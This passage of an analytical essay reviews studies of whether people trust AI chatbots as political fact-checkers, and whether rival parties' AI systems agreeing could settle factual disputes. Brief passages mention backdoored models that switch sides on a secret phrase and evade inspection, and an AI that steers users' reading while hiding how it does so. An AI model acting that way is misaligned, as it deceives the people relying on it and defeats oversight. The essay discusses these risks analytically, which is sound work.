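The general note in DiGiuseppe and Robison's ChatGPT study did not mention a party either, but it had almost no effect. The wording probably explains the difference. Their note reassured participants that companies were working to reduce bias, while Orchinik and Rand warned participants that chatbots can have motives of their own. People seem to resist when they suspect that somebody is using the chatbot to change their minds, and a partisan owner is only one possible reason to suspect this.

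Orchinik and Rand's warning reduced the chatbot's influence without significantly lowering general trust in AI. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reported nearly the opposite in two earlier experiments. A message designed to discredit AI lowered general trust in what it produces, but a misleading article still influenced people's reasoning, whether they thought a human or an AI had written it. A poll about trust in AI could therefore miss a loss of influence or suggest one that has not happened.

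### Fact-checks from the other side's chatbot

In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information*, He, Horne and Nevo (2026) built two chatbots with opposite politics. Both used the same OpenAI model and could search the web, but one could search only left-leaning news sites and the other only right-leaning ones. Each also had instructions to express its side's outlook. Nobody told participants which way the chatbots leaned, but they saw lists of typical sources, such as the Guardian and MSNBC for one and Fox News and Breitbart for the other, and most worked out the leaning.

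The 705 participants first rated how much they trusted eight recent political headlines, from 1 to 5. Half the headlines were false. Half were good news for one party and half for the other. Participants then asked a chatbot about each headline and rated the headline again. In the first experiment, 412 people used each of the two chatbots for four headlines. In the second, 293 people chose one chatbot and used it for all eight.

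| Headline and verdict | Change in trust, first experiment | Change in trust, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| True, and the chatbot said so | +0.93 | +1.09 |
| True, but the chatbot called it false | −0.96 | −1.02 |
| False, and the chatbot said so | −0.78 | −0.85 |
| False, but the chatbot called it true | +0.45 | +0.27 |

Corrections worked even when they came from the other side's chatbot. Political distance mattered only in the first experiment, and only for true headlines that favoured the other party. A chatbot that the participant thought politically distant raised trust in those headlines less than a more moderate one did.

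That exception makes sense if people discount a verdict that serves the source's own side. But then Republicans should also have resisted when a left-wing chatbot rejected good news for their party, and the researchers found no such effect for false headlines.

Wrong verdicts also swayed people, and a true headline lost about as much trust from a wrong verdict as it gained from a correct one. Answers of "unverifiable" had less consistent effects but usually lowered trust in the headline, so a chatbot that gives no verdict can still hurt one side. The two chatbots were right about 80–90% of the time, partly because they had to cite professional fact-checkers where possible. General-purpose chatbots have sometimes done much worse. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2023), an early version of ChatGPT called only 15% of true headlines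 true, and its mistakes lowered people's belief in accurate news.

In the second experiment, 89% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. People evidently care about a chatbot's politics when choosing one, even though its politics make little difference to whether they believe its answers. But since so few people chose an opposing chatbot, the experiment provides little evidence of how they would have reacted to one.

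### Why one study found a larger loss

In both studies, a chatbot linked to the other party kept most of its influence, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. But the warnings about ChatGPT reduced its influence by about a quarter, while the politics of He and colleagues' chatbots made hardly any difference. The studies' designs differ in at least three ways that could explain this.

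In the ChatGPT study, someone else accused the chatbot of partisanship, and participants could not inspect its training data to check the accusation. In the study by He and colleagues, people could see which news sites each answer relied on. A conservative might distrust the Guardian in general but accept its report of what a senator said, especially if the chatbot also cited a fact-checking site. Visible sources can reveal a political lean but also give people a reason to believe a particular answer.

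The topics were different too. Someone who thinks rent control works may have thought so for years and voted accordingly. Few people are attached to a headline from last month, and they lose little by learning that it is false. Economic claims are also harder to check against a document, so people have to rely more on the advisor.

The chatbots also had different jobs. ChatGPT was trying to talk people out of a belief, which gave them an obvious reason to question its motives. In the study by He and colleagues, participants asked the questions themselves and wanted to know whether something was true. If this difference matters most, accusations of bias would do less damage to a chatbot that people consult for facts than to one that argues with them. Researchers could test this by attaching DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings to a fact-checking chatbot, which neither study did.

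He and colleagues also had no group that rated the headlines twice without using a chatbot. Some participants may have changed their ratings only because they thought they were expected to, which could hide differences between friendly and hostile chatbots.

### AI labels and human labels

Some researchers hoped that people would see a machine as having no side, which would make premise 3 false. Moon and Kahlor (2025), in *Fact-checking in the age of AI*, found some support for this idea. Participants read a false Twitter post about climate change, nuclear energy or Covid-19 that made one of the two parties look bad, followed by a fact-check that cited either human scientists or an AI. According to *Don’t Believe Everything You Read Online*, from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, people judged the fact-check in a less partisan way when they thought it came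 from an AI. They were more likely to call it balanced even when it rejected a story that hurt the other party.

Other studies of short fact-checks had similar results. *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking* (Chae and Tewksbury, 2024) found that Republicans sometimes saw less bias in a fact-check when they knew an AI was involved. *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (He and colleagues), an experiment with 2,049 people, found that warnings lowered trust in false information slightly more when they came from AI than when they came from fact-checkers, the platform or other users. This advantage appeared among people with little trust in news organisations. AI may have done well in these studies mainly because many participants already distrusted the human alternative.

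AI's advantage disappears when the alternative is a more respected human. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans a message about one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the messages, but some participants read that a human policy expert had written theirs, some read that an "expert AI model" had, and some read nothing about the author. The messages moved opinion by almost ten points out of 100 whatever the label, and participants' party made no clear difference. However, the researchers deliberately chose issues that do not divide the parties, and they collected their data in 2024.

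In *Artificial Influence?*, Goel, Bergeron and colleagues had 1,690 Americans who held a false or unsupported belief discuss it with ChatGPT. Some knew it was ChatGPT, while others thought it was an expert or a fellow participant. ChatGPT was more persuasive when people thought it was an expert, but no more persuasive under its own name than as a fellow participant. People who considered AI objective were no more likely than others to be persuaded by it.

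A more recent result is worse for AI. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, recruited 554 people in Britain and the United States who believed a conspiracy theory about Covid-19. Confidence in the theory fell by about 7 points out of 100 among people who knew they were debating an AI and by about 13 among those who thought they were debating a student, a journalist or a trainee social worker. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral than the AI, the opposite of what the researchers had expected.

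Part of that difference may come from the method. The researchers removed 87 people who doubted they were talking to a human, which could have left a more trusting group. Esther Boissin and colleagues had used almost the same method for conspiracy theories in general and found no difference between the labels. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people may have become warier of chatbots since then, or may care more about the source when the subject is health. In *Fact-Checking Misinformation in the Age of AI*, Zhang, Fang and Pan (2026) also found that people rated AI fact-checks lower in quality than human ones, but rated those by humans and AI together more highly.

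These results do not show that people generally believe machines are impartial. Any advantage AI has is modest and depends on which human source it is compared with. Most of the labels also said only "AI" or named ChatGPT, whereas some real chatbots have owners whose politics are well known. In *@Grok Is This True?*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026) tested fact-checks from Grok and Perplexity. Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Grok had acquired its partisan reputation before the study began, so this may be the most realistic evidence for the third premise.

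### What a single session leaves out

These experiments all measured reactions within a single session. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) studied an AI assistant that argued for or against a universal basic income during ordinary use, without telling people that it was trying to persuade them. Their views hardly changed over the eight weeks. But only 44% of them had a conversation in which the assistant made its case, so the result may just mean that people seldom discuss basic income with an assistant. Also, nobody accused the assistant of bias during the study.

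The argument from precedent concerns the effect of years of verdicts. In the deficit example, trust fell further each time an arbiter gave the same unwelcome answer. DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants heard about only one issue. Participants in the study by He and colleagues received eight verdicts, but the researchers measured trust in the headlines and did not track whether each unwelcome verdict reduced trust in the chatbot. The effect of an accusation could grow with repetition or fade as people find the chatbot useful.

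The warnings also came from researchers, on one screen, in a neutral tone. Voters are more likely to hear the accusation repeatedly from a party leader, along with reasons to be angry. A politician's accusation might persuade fewer people than a researcher's because listeners know politicians have an interest in making it. But it might do more harm, because loyal supporters hear it from someone they like and repeat it to one another.

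Participants also had to finish the conversation to complete the study, while a voter can close the app. If an accusation reduced persuasion by 28% in each conversation and also made a quarter of users stop asking, the chatbot would keep 0.72 × 0.75 = 54% of its influence, a total loss of 46%. The fall in willingness to use ChatGPT again suggests that some people would leave, but the study couldn't show how many. They might move to a chatbot that agrees with them, as He and colleagues' participants did when they had the choice.

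### Compared with human sources

Human sources can keep their influence even when people connect them with the other party. Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand found in 2023 that policy arguments persuaded partisans just as much when their own party's leader disagreed. *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate* describes an experiment with 3,231 people in Britain and the United States. Participants were no less open to other views when a counterargument came from a supporter of the other party. Evidence and a respectful tone mattered more than which party the person supported.

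In other cases the loss is large. Jin Woo Kim found in 2025 that information about Barack Obama's health law moved opinion by six points in a calm setting but only three in a hostile one, where people had first thought about their party loyalty and the information came with insults. Martel and Rand showed that fact-checkers' labels lost a similar share of their effect on belief among the people who most distrusted fact-checkers. The 28% loss for ChatGPT lies between these results and the studies that found no loss.

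The third premise therefore seems roughly right, though the comparison is loose because these studies used different messages and measured different things. None of them made the same accusation against both an AI and a human institution. A direct test would give people one estimate of a bill's cost, attribute it to either the Congressional Budget Office or a chatbot, and tell half of each group that the source favours the other party. If the accusation reduced the chatbot's influence much less than the budget office's, that would be evidence against the premise.

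People may continue to learn from an AI even if they call it partisan. That might not protect its public role, just as it did not protect that of Meta's fact-checkers. An AI that produced official estimates could be just as vulnerable, because the losing party would only have to persuade voters that the government should not use it.

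## Whether agreement between rival AI systems could settle disputes

A politician can dismiss a chatbot's answer as partisan, but that would be awkward if their own party's chatbot gave the same answer. Parties never had a cheap way to build a second Congressional Budget Office and see whether it reached the same figure, but AI may soon let them do something similar. If agreement between rival systems could win over the side that a verdict hurts, the fourth premise of the argument from precedent, that nothing peculiar to AI breaks the pattern, would be false.

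Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of advanced AI, made the best-developed case for this in 2024 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives careers advice. He had in mind systems far more capable than the ones available then. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Developers can train an AI to predict what happens in the world and score it on accuracy.
2. Each political side can train its own system this way, or have experts it trusts inspect one.
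3. Honest systems will give the same answers, whoever builds them.
4. People who can't check the systems themselves can still see that rival sides' systems agree.
5. Leaders need accurate advice even if much of the public ignores it.
6. A small share of swing voters who listen is enough to change how politicians behave.

Shulman compares agreement between rival AI systems to agreement among scientists about geology. Scientists of every religion accept plate tectonics, and someone who knows no geology can reasonably take their agreement as evidence that the theory is true.

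His main example is the Covid-19 pandemic. Donald Trump wanted a vaccine before the 2020 election, and a trusted AI advisor could have told him how to test vaccines faster and which regulatory delays to remove. Politicians afraid of paying for a vaccine that might not work could have cited a public AI forecast that the gamble was worth it. Later, a system that conservatives trusted, perhaps Grok, could have told Republicans that opposition to vaccines was killing conservatives in particular.

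### The forecasting record

Training AI systems to predict accurately already works well. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025 they had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

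ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with "superforecasters" (people with exceptional records at predicting events), gave a similar result in July 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, systems from the start-up Cassi AI, Elon Musk's xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the humans. These companies have very different political reputations, so the fact that their systems did about equally well is encouraging for Shulman.

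Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment, the superforecasters' own company, has an interest in the answer, but the institute acknowledges the problem and planned a new round for autumn 2026.

Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the price works as a rough probability. The test shows entrants that price. Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, calculated that 442 entrants did worse than the price on these questions and that none did reliably better. Two systems that start from the market price will tend to agree, whether or not either has reasoned well.

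Large political and economic questions are also harder to learn from than small ones. Developers could train a system on what happened to a million different workers, whose lives are mostly separate. But there is only one world economy, and Shulman points out that learning about the 2008 recession also teaches a system a good deal about unemployment and health in the following years. Voters therefore have to use an advisor's record on thousands of small questions to judge whether to trust it on the few large ones they care about most.

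### Building a system or inspecting one

Few political parties could afford to train a leading model. Most would adapt one a company had already trained, as Trump's media company did when it built a chatbot on Perplexity's technology. A party that does this inherits whatever the company put into the model, deliberately or not, so the party would still want to inspect it.

Shulman hopes that interpretability, the study of the inner workings of neural networks, will make this possible. Experts from each side would find where a model represents what is true, rather than what people like to hear, and read its answer from there. Collin Burns and colleagues tried an early version in 2022. They searched a model's internal activity for a pattern that is consistent in the way truth should be, with a statement's negation scoring low when the statement scores high.

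A year later, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed that other patterns can pass the same test. In one experiment, they gave a model film reviews and added a sentence about whether a character called Alice thought each review was positive. The method tended to find Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive. On political questions, the method might similarly find what a typical newspaper would say, and this mistake could be very hard to notice.

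Interpretability has improved since then, but in late 2026 researchers could still identify only some of the concepts a large model uses and had no complete account of how it reaches its answers. No tool could assure two hostile parties that a model was reporting what it believed.

Inspectors could also miss deliberate sabotage. Someone can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase and then switch sides. Shulman concedes that experts can't reliably find such backdoors and compares the task to finding every security flaw in Windows.

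A party may not need to trust a model's motives if it can check the model's reasoning. Checking an argument is often easier than coming up with it, so Shulman suggests that a party with a weaker model could use it to cross-examine a stronger one. Similarly, Forethought proposes that a model write out a justification for each answer, which a reader can check at every point. It also suggests working out what government auditors and opposition parties would need to verify a company's claims about its model. With enough expertise and computing power, they could repeat the company's main experiments or even retrain the model.

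The timing of each side's access also matters. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote Forethought's list of proposals, has argued that AI companies, governments and opposition parties may need powerful advisory systems at about the same time, so that they can check one another. If a government has one for a year before the opposition does, the opposition can't confirm the system's answers during that year, and its safest response to an unwelcome answer is to call the system rigged. The opposition would then be embarrassed to accept the same answer from its own system later.

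### When agreement is evidence

The deficit example shows why agreement between rival systems could persuade people. Citizen A thought there was only a 20% chance that a bill would raise the deficit, and a verdict from an arbiter that might have been biased raised this to 45%. Suppose the verdict instead comes from the AI system of A's own party. A thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is honest, and that a biased one would always take the party's side and say the bill leaves the deficit alone. Since the system said the opposite, A concludes that it is honest. A's probability that the bill raises the deficit becomes 0.18 ÷ (0.18 + 0.08), or about 69%. If the other party's system independently gives the same verdict, that probability rises to about 88%.

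The second increase depends on the systems making mistakes independently. If honest systems always make the same mistakes, A learns nothing new from the other party's verdict, and A's belief stays at 0.69.

AI systems share mistakes, partly because companies train them on much of the same text. In 2025, Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 language models. On one test, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

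Models can also agree because they use the same sources. For *I Asked Ten AIs to Call the Midterms*, Wheeler (2026) told ten chatbots from American, Chinese and French companies to consult the polls, the betting markets and his own election model. All ten predicted that Democrats would win both the House and the Senate. Without that material, six predicted that Republicans would keep the Senate. This was a political commentator's informal test, but it suggests that the ten chatbots were mostly repeating a few sources. Models that choose their own sources may be more independent, since Miyazaki and Thompson found that most pairs of models shared fewer than a tenth of their sources.

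Adding more systems doesn't necessarily help. In the Metaculus tournament, the ten best bots were level with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points per question. The weight given to an agreement should depend more on the systems' records than on how many of them agree.

There is a little evidence on politically charged questions. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, a report by political scientists who monitor American democracy, compares summer 2026 forecasts by experts, Metaculus users and AI systems. The three groups' forecasts broadly agreed that nobody was likely to block the certification of a midterm result over fraud or foreign interference. Experts and AI systems both rated it somewhat likely that the Justice Department would investigate or prosecute a prominent opposition politician in 2027 or 2028.

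But the AI systems gave a higher probability than the humans did that at least two losing candidates in competitive races for governor or the Senate would refuse to concede. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows that the three AI companies made their forecasts up to six weeks apart, so the forecasters didn't all have the same information. None of the three systems belongs to a political party, so even complete agreement would not have tested Shulman's claim about rival sides.

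Evidence from X is less encouraging. In Renault, Mosleh and Rand's study, Grok and Perplexity agreed on only about half of the posts both had rated. On about one post in seven, one chatbot called the claim true and the other called it false. These were 2025 products answering quickly in public, so better systems might agree more often. The split between Grok and GPT over whom to vote for is weaker evidence against Shulman, because choosing a candidate is not a factual question.

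### Parties and users who prefer to disagree

A party that expects accurate answers to hurt it can refuse to build an honest system, or build one that always takes its side. Shulman accepts that people without technical skills may then be unable to tell which system is honest. This is a serious weakness, because the side a verdict would hurt can prevent agreement when it would be most useful.

Shulman replies that such a system would have to reason normally about whether a computer program will run but differently about anything that embarrasses the party. Outsiders could check for this difference by comparing the system's accuracy on political and non-political questions of similar difficulty. A party could call that test biased too, but a long public record of failed political forecasts would be harder to explain away.

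Shulman himself worries that users may also want a system that protects their beliefs. He doubts that many people would choose an advisor that openly promised to lie to them. Even the Soviet Communist Party called its newspaper *Pravda*, or "truth". But people enjoy news that supports their side, and might ask an AI to help them stay true to their religious or political values. The AI could then choose what they read and steer them away from thinking about how it does this. Forethought adds that some communities might press their members to use such filters.

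Rob Wiblin, the podcast's host, answered that most people he knows would hate to shut themselves off from opposing evidence. Shulman's best guess is that AI will greatly improve public understanding and lead people to largely agree on factual questions, although he thinks it could also make things much worse.

The evidence so far doesn't settle which of them is right. When He and colleagues let people choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning chatbot, most chose the one that shared their politics. But both chatbots were usually correct, so choosing an advisor from their own side didn't mean choosing a dishonest one. Calvert's work also suggests that choosing a like-minded advisor can be sensible.

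### How soon anyone finds out

AI systems are more likely to converge on the truth when something corrects their errors, and voters can judge a system's record only if they see how its predictions turned out. Whether either happens depends heavily on the kind of question.

| Question | When the answer comes | What people can still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Is this formal proof valid? | As soon as a computer checks it | Whether the formal statement means what people think it means |
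| Will it rain on Saturday? | On Saturday | Very little |
| Who will win the election? | Within days or weeks | Whether the count was honest |
| What will this tax cut do to deficits over ten years? | Never in full | What would have happened without the tax cut |
| Should schools close in a pandemic? | Never | How to weigh lives against lost learning |

Mathematics comes closest to Shulman's ideal. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville 2026) points out that AI systems now solve important open problems. If a system writes its proof in a formal language, a program called a proof checker can verify every step. Anyone who distrusts the company behind the proof can run the checker themselves, so nobody has to trust the AI.

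Weather forecasts are also soon proved right or wrong, and people in both parties trust the Weather Channel. YouGov (2026) found that Americans were 50 points more likely to call its news trustworthy than untrustworthy, the highest score of 48 news outlets. Only ten of the outlets were more trusted than distrusted in both parties. Many of those ten are known for business and financial news, whose readers can lose money if the information is wrong. The parties' net trust in CNN differed by 85 points.

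The Weather Channel's popularity fits the idea that people trust sources whose claims they can check. But its forecasts also rarely help or hurt a political party, and the poll can't show which explanation matters more. A National Weather Service forecast did become politically contentious in September 2019, when a local office contradicted Trump's claim that Hurricane Dorian would probably hit Alabama. The storm missed Alabama, but the service's parent agency still issued an unsigned statement criticising the local office.

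Election forecasts can be accurate too. *Who will win the midterms?* (Stanton, 2026) reports that an average of national polls gave Republicans a 2.5-point lead before the 2022 midterms, and they won the vote for the House by 2.8. *How well can we predict elections?* (Grossmann, 2026) reports that the political scientist Michael Franz looked back as far as the 1960s and found that professional election analysts had been surprisingly good even without modern tools. But a clear outcome doesn't always settle the argument, as the 2020 presidential election showed.

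A law's ten-year budget effects are much harder to check, because nobody sees the deficit a different law would have produced. Two AI systems could agree on estimates of these effects for decades without anyone discovering that they shared a mistake.

Even an observable outcome may come too late to settle a dispute. For *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) asked two companies' AI forecasters for the probability that the US rate of colds would halve by 2040. They gave 7% and 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%. Their agreement is reassuring, but nobody can check the forecasts until 2040, and even then one outcome can't show whether 7% was the right probability.

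A forecast can also be accurate but not very useful. De Neufville, who works with one of the AI forecasting companies, argues that decision makers need to know why something is likely and what would make it less likely. Such explanations are harder to score than probabilities, which researchers can score once the outcome is known.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers written by leading AI agents. Estimating a law's effects is often closer to open-ended research than to arithmetic, because the analyst has to decide which past cases are comparable and which studies to believe. Rival systems may therefore agree most reliably on questions with easily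 checked answers, which parties have the least reason to fight about.

Shulman proposes testing methods of reasoning on questions with known answers, then using the best ones on questions nobody can check. One method is to state a hypothesis before looking at the data. Another is to ask whether the same evidence would seem convincing if it favoured the other party. Researchers would measure which methods make AI systems more accurate, and test whether a system trying to deceive them could get a falsehood past these rules of reasoning. Shulman wants the rules to be few and simple so nobody can hide the answers they want inside them.

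He is encouraged by a reform in scientific publishing. By his account, only about half of the studies in leading journals produce the same result when other researchers repeat them. The record is much better for Registered Reports, which journals agree to publish before anyone knows the results. That is a good reason to think rules can reduce bias, but researchers can't repeat a national tax cut the way they can repeat these studies.

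Some policies get a real test. In 2008 Oregon used a lottery to decide who could apply for its public health insurance, which let researchers compare the winners with the losers. If several rival AI systems predicted results like these before seeing them, they would deserve more trust on similar policies elsewhere. This seems the most promising way to extend Shulman's argument to disputed policies, though few laws assign people by lottery.

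Better forecasts can't settle disputes about values, such as whether to close schools in a pandemic. If rival AI systems agreed on an answer, it might only be because similar training gave them the same values, and a parent with different values would have no reason to defer to them.

The fourth premise is therefore weakest for factual questions with quick, public answers. It still seems mostly right for estimates like those of the Congressional Budget Office. Agreement between AI systems would be some evidence that an estimate is right, but a suspicious voter could reasonably attribute it to shared training, and there might never be an outcome to prove that voter wrong.

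### Leaders and swing voters

Shulman thinks accurate AI advice could improve policy even if many voters reject the advice. A president can have allies build or check a system, then act on its advice without convincing anyone else. Since voters punish failure, the president has a reason to want policies that work.

Wiblin objected that an opposition party might want the government's policies to fail. In 2020, for example, Democrats could have asked their own AI advisor how to delay the vaccine until after the election. Shulman replied that such a plan would horrify most people, and that parties get away with obstruction mainly because voters blame the wrong people. Better AI advice could help voters see who was responsible, but only if they believed it.

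A leader can also follow a system's advice in private and attack it in public. Republican leaders did something similar in 2025 when they called the Congressional Budget Office untrustworthy but kept using its economists. Shulman may be right about how leaders would use AI, but that gives little reason to expect both parties to trust it.

His point about swing voters has the same limitation. He suggests that politicians would behave very differently if even 5% of voters took AI assessments of the parties seriously and voted accordingly. Suppose a party is on course to win 52% to 48%, and an AI assessment that it has governed badly persuades these voters to vote against it. If half of them had planned to vote for the party, 2.5% of the electorate would switch, and the party would lose 49.5% to 50.5%.

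The number of people involved, 5% of voters, is realistic, since YouGov found in May 2026 that 6% of Americans had got news from AI chatbots in the past month. But reading news from a chatbot is very different from letting it decide one's vote. These voters would also have to ask whether they would have been better off under the other party, which nobody can observe. Even if they got reliable answers and changed the result of an election, the other 95% could still trust only their own side's AI.

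## Design choices that might keep an AI advisor acceptable to both sides

A company with customers in both parties has a commercial reason to build an advisor that neither party finds hostile. The fifth premise of the argument from precedent is that no workable design will achieve this. To refute that premise, an advisor would have to keep giving verdicts that some people dislike while keeping the partisan gap small, and its owner would have to leave it alone when its answers became inconvenient.

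### Telling a model to be neutral

The simplest change is to instruct the model to be neutral, which Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall tested in 2025. They put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge the slant of the answers (Harrison 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). Participants compared answers head to head without knowing which model produced them, and made 180,126 evaluations in all.

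On 18 of the 30 questions, participants thought nearly all the models leaned left. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw it in those of seven. Participants saw four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. The average ratings across all participants for Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral.

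The researchers then told models to take a neutral stance. Without that instruction, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba had argued for abolishing the death penalty and mentioned neither victims' families nor deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model gave strong arguments on both sides and noted that the states disagree. Participants saw less slant in the neutral answers, rated them higher in quality, were more likely to trust them and were more willing to consider using the model. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), perceived slant fell most among Republicans.

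This is good evidence against the fifth premise, because a one-line instruction won over some of the people who had felt most hostile to the answers. *AI's Political Architecture* reports that in a follow-up in late 2025, Democrats, Republicans and independents all rated unslanted answers higher in quality than slanted ones. That comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it.

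But the questions were mostly about values, and a model can present both sides of the death penalty debate without saying anything false. An estimate of a bill's cost leaves much less room for ambivalence. Hall told Harrison that users might even see a plain "I'll just tell you facts" tone as bias. His team planned to test questions with clear factual answers.

Milder wording alone is not enough to win trust from the other side. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, Feroz and Kunst (2026) had an AI rewrite opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. When the AI only replaced emotive words with moderate ones, 179 Republicans trusted the headlines no more than the originals. In a second experiment, the AI changed how each headline framed the issue. Conservatives then found the headlines more trustworthy and more complete, and liberals did not react against them. However, changing the frame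 can also change what the author meant.

A balanced answer also needs space. When the Washington Post limited answers to 30 words, 80% of those from OpenAI's model were wholly left-leaning. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a repeat of that test with similar results. Removing the word limit cut the share of one-sided answers to 62%, and removing the newspaper's other instructions too cut it to 34%. A company that makes its chatbot answer briefly may therefore also make it look partisan.

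### Companies that grade themselves

Two companies published their own tests of political bias in the autumn of 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each question, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. An OpenAI model scored the answers from 0 to 1 for five faults:

- dismissing the user's view
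- amplifying the user's view
- giving political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than the other
- refusing to answer without good reason

The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for political bias than earlier models, the worst of which had scored only 0.138. Angry questions from a liberal viewpoint distorted the answers most.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones. The test also left out web search, which may explain much of the difference between Grok's and ChatGPT's election picks.

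Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes a test with 1,350 pairs of requests. Each pair asks for the same kind of help for opposing political positions, such as a case for Democratic healthcare policy and a case for Republican healthcare policy. A model counts as even-handed if it helps both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, two Anthropic models 95% and 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. Anthropic cautions that it ran some rivals' models without their usual instructions, tested only single replies, and used mainly American topics.

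Grok scored high on Anthropic's test, but in the follow-up to Westwood, Grimmer and Hall's study, the public judged it the most left-slanted major model. Both results could be right, because a model can write equally good essays for either side on request and still lean one way when a user asks what the country should do. A company whose model passes Anthropic's test could therefore still lose the trust of half its users.

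Both companies also used their own models as graders. Anthropic checked its grader against GPT-5 and found that the two agreed on 92% of pairs, whereas human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But AI models share mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that the public would agree with them. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

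Hall's research found that AI graders often disagree with Americans about which answers are slanted. Similarly, when Feroz and Kunst had six AI models play conservative readers, all six predicted that replacing emotive words would work, but it had no effect on real conservatives. Hall adds that people are unlikely to accept a company's rating of its own product, however good the rating is. Anthropic published its questions and its grader's instructions, so Republicans and Democrats could repeat the test with their own human raters. Hall told Harrison that surveys as large as his are too expensive to run regularly, but a few hundred raters from each party might be enough to catch a large slant.

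### Eight approximations and what they give up

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no system can be fully neutral, because the centre is itself a political position and staying silent favours whichever side is already stronger. They think developers can still come closer to neutrality, and they compare eight ways of doing so.

| Technique | How it works | Main cost |
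|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The system declines to answer | Users learn nothing |
| Avoidance | It gives related facts but no answer | Users may be confused, or see the facts as an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | It presents every reasonable view | Someone must decide what is reasonable, and weak views can look strong |
| Output transparency | It labels a slanted answer as slanted | The answer may persuade people anyway |
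| Uniform neutrality | It treats all users and similar topics alike | It cannot adapt to a user's values |
| Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own lean | It can reinforce what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer documents the system's leanings | The leanings remain |
| Neutrality through diversity | Systems with different leanings compete | Users get contradictory answers |

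Most of these fail the fifth premise's test of a workable design. Refusal and avoidance prevent conflict by giving no verdict. Reflective neutrality and diversity let each side have an advisor it trusts, but not the same one, so the partisan gap in trust for each system could remain just as wide. Labels are honest, but in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning that ChatGPT leaned towards the other party reduced its influence by about a quarter.

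Fisher and colleagues also propose a "political nutrition label" that would list a model's leanings on economic and social questions and their likely sources. They leave open who would write it. Because the tests of Grok disagree so much, each party would probably want to choose the test used for the label.

Pluralism and uniform treatment are more promising because the system still answers and both parties see the same answers. Pluralism was already common in early 2025. When Fisher and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for political opinions, it presented several views 99% of the time.

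### When balance misleads

Presenting two sides can mislead people. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff examined articles about global warming that four leading American newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes alone explain it, although most climate scientists accepted the first. Gemini made a worse mistake in February 2024. When a user asked whether Elon Musk's tweeted memes or Hitler had harmed society more, it said each person had to decide for themselves. Google quickly fixed that reply.

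Telling people how many experts hold each view may not be enough to show them where experts agree. In an experiment Derek Koehler published in 2016, participants saw how many economists on a panel took each side of a question. Those who also read one comment from each side were worse at distinguishing questions on which the economists agreed from questions that divided them.

A better answer to the objection is to balance values but not facts. Hall recommends that a model explain the trade-offs when a question depends on values, and state plainly when the evidence is overwhelming. For example, an AI advisor could give supporters and opponents of a minimum wage increase an answer both could use. It could estimate how many people the increase would lift out of poverty and how many jobs it would eliminate, give the uncertainty in both figures, and explain that the choice depends on how much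 weight the user gives to poverty and to employment.

Separating factual questions from questions of values has two weaknesses. Somebody has to decide which questions count as factual, and a party that expects to lose on the facts will want to call the question one of values. Hall suggests that companies publish how their models classify questions and let outsiders check it, without trying to impose one official view of what counts as evidence.

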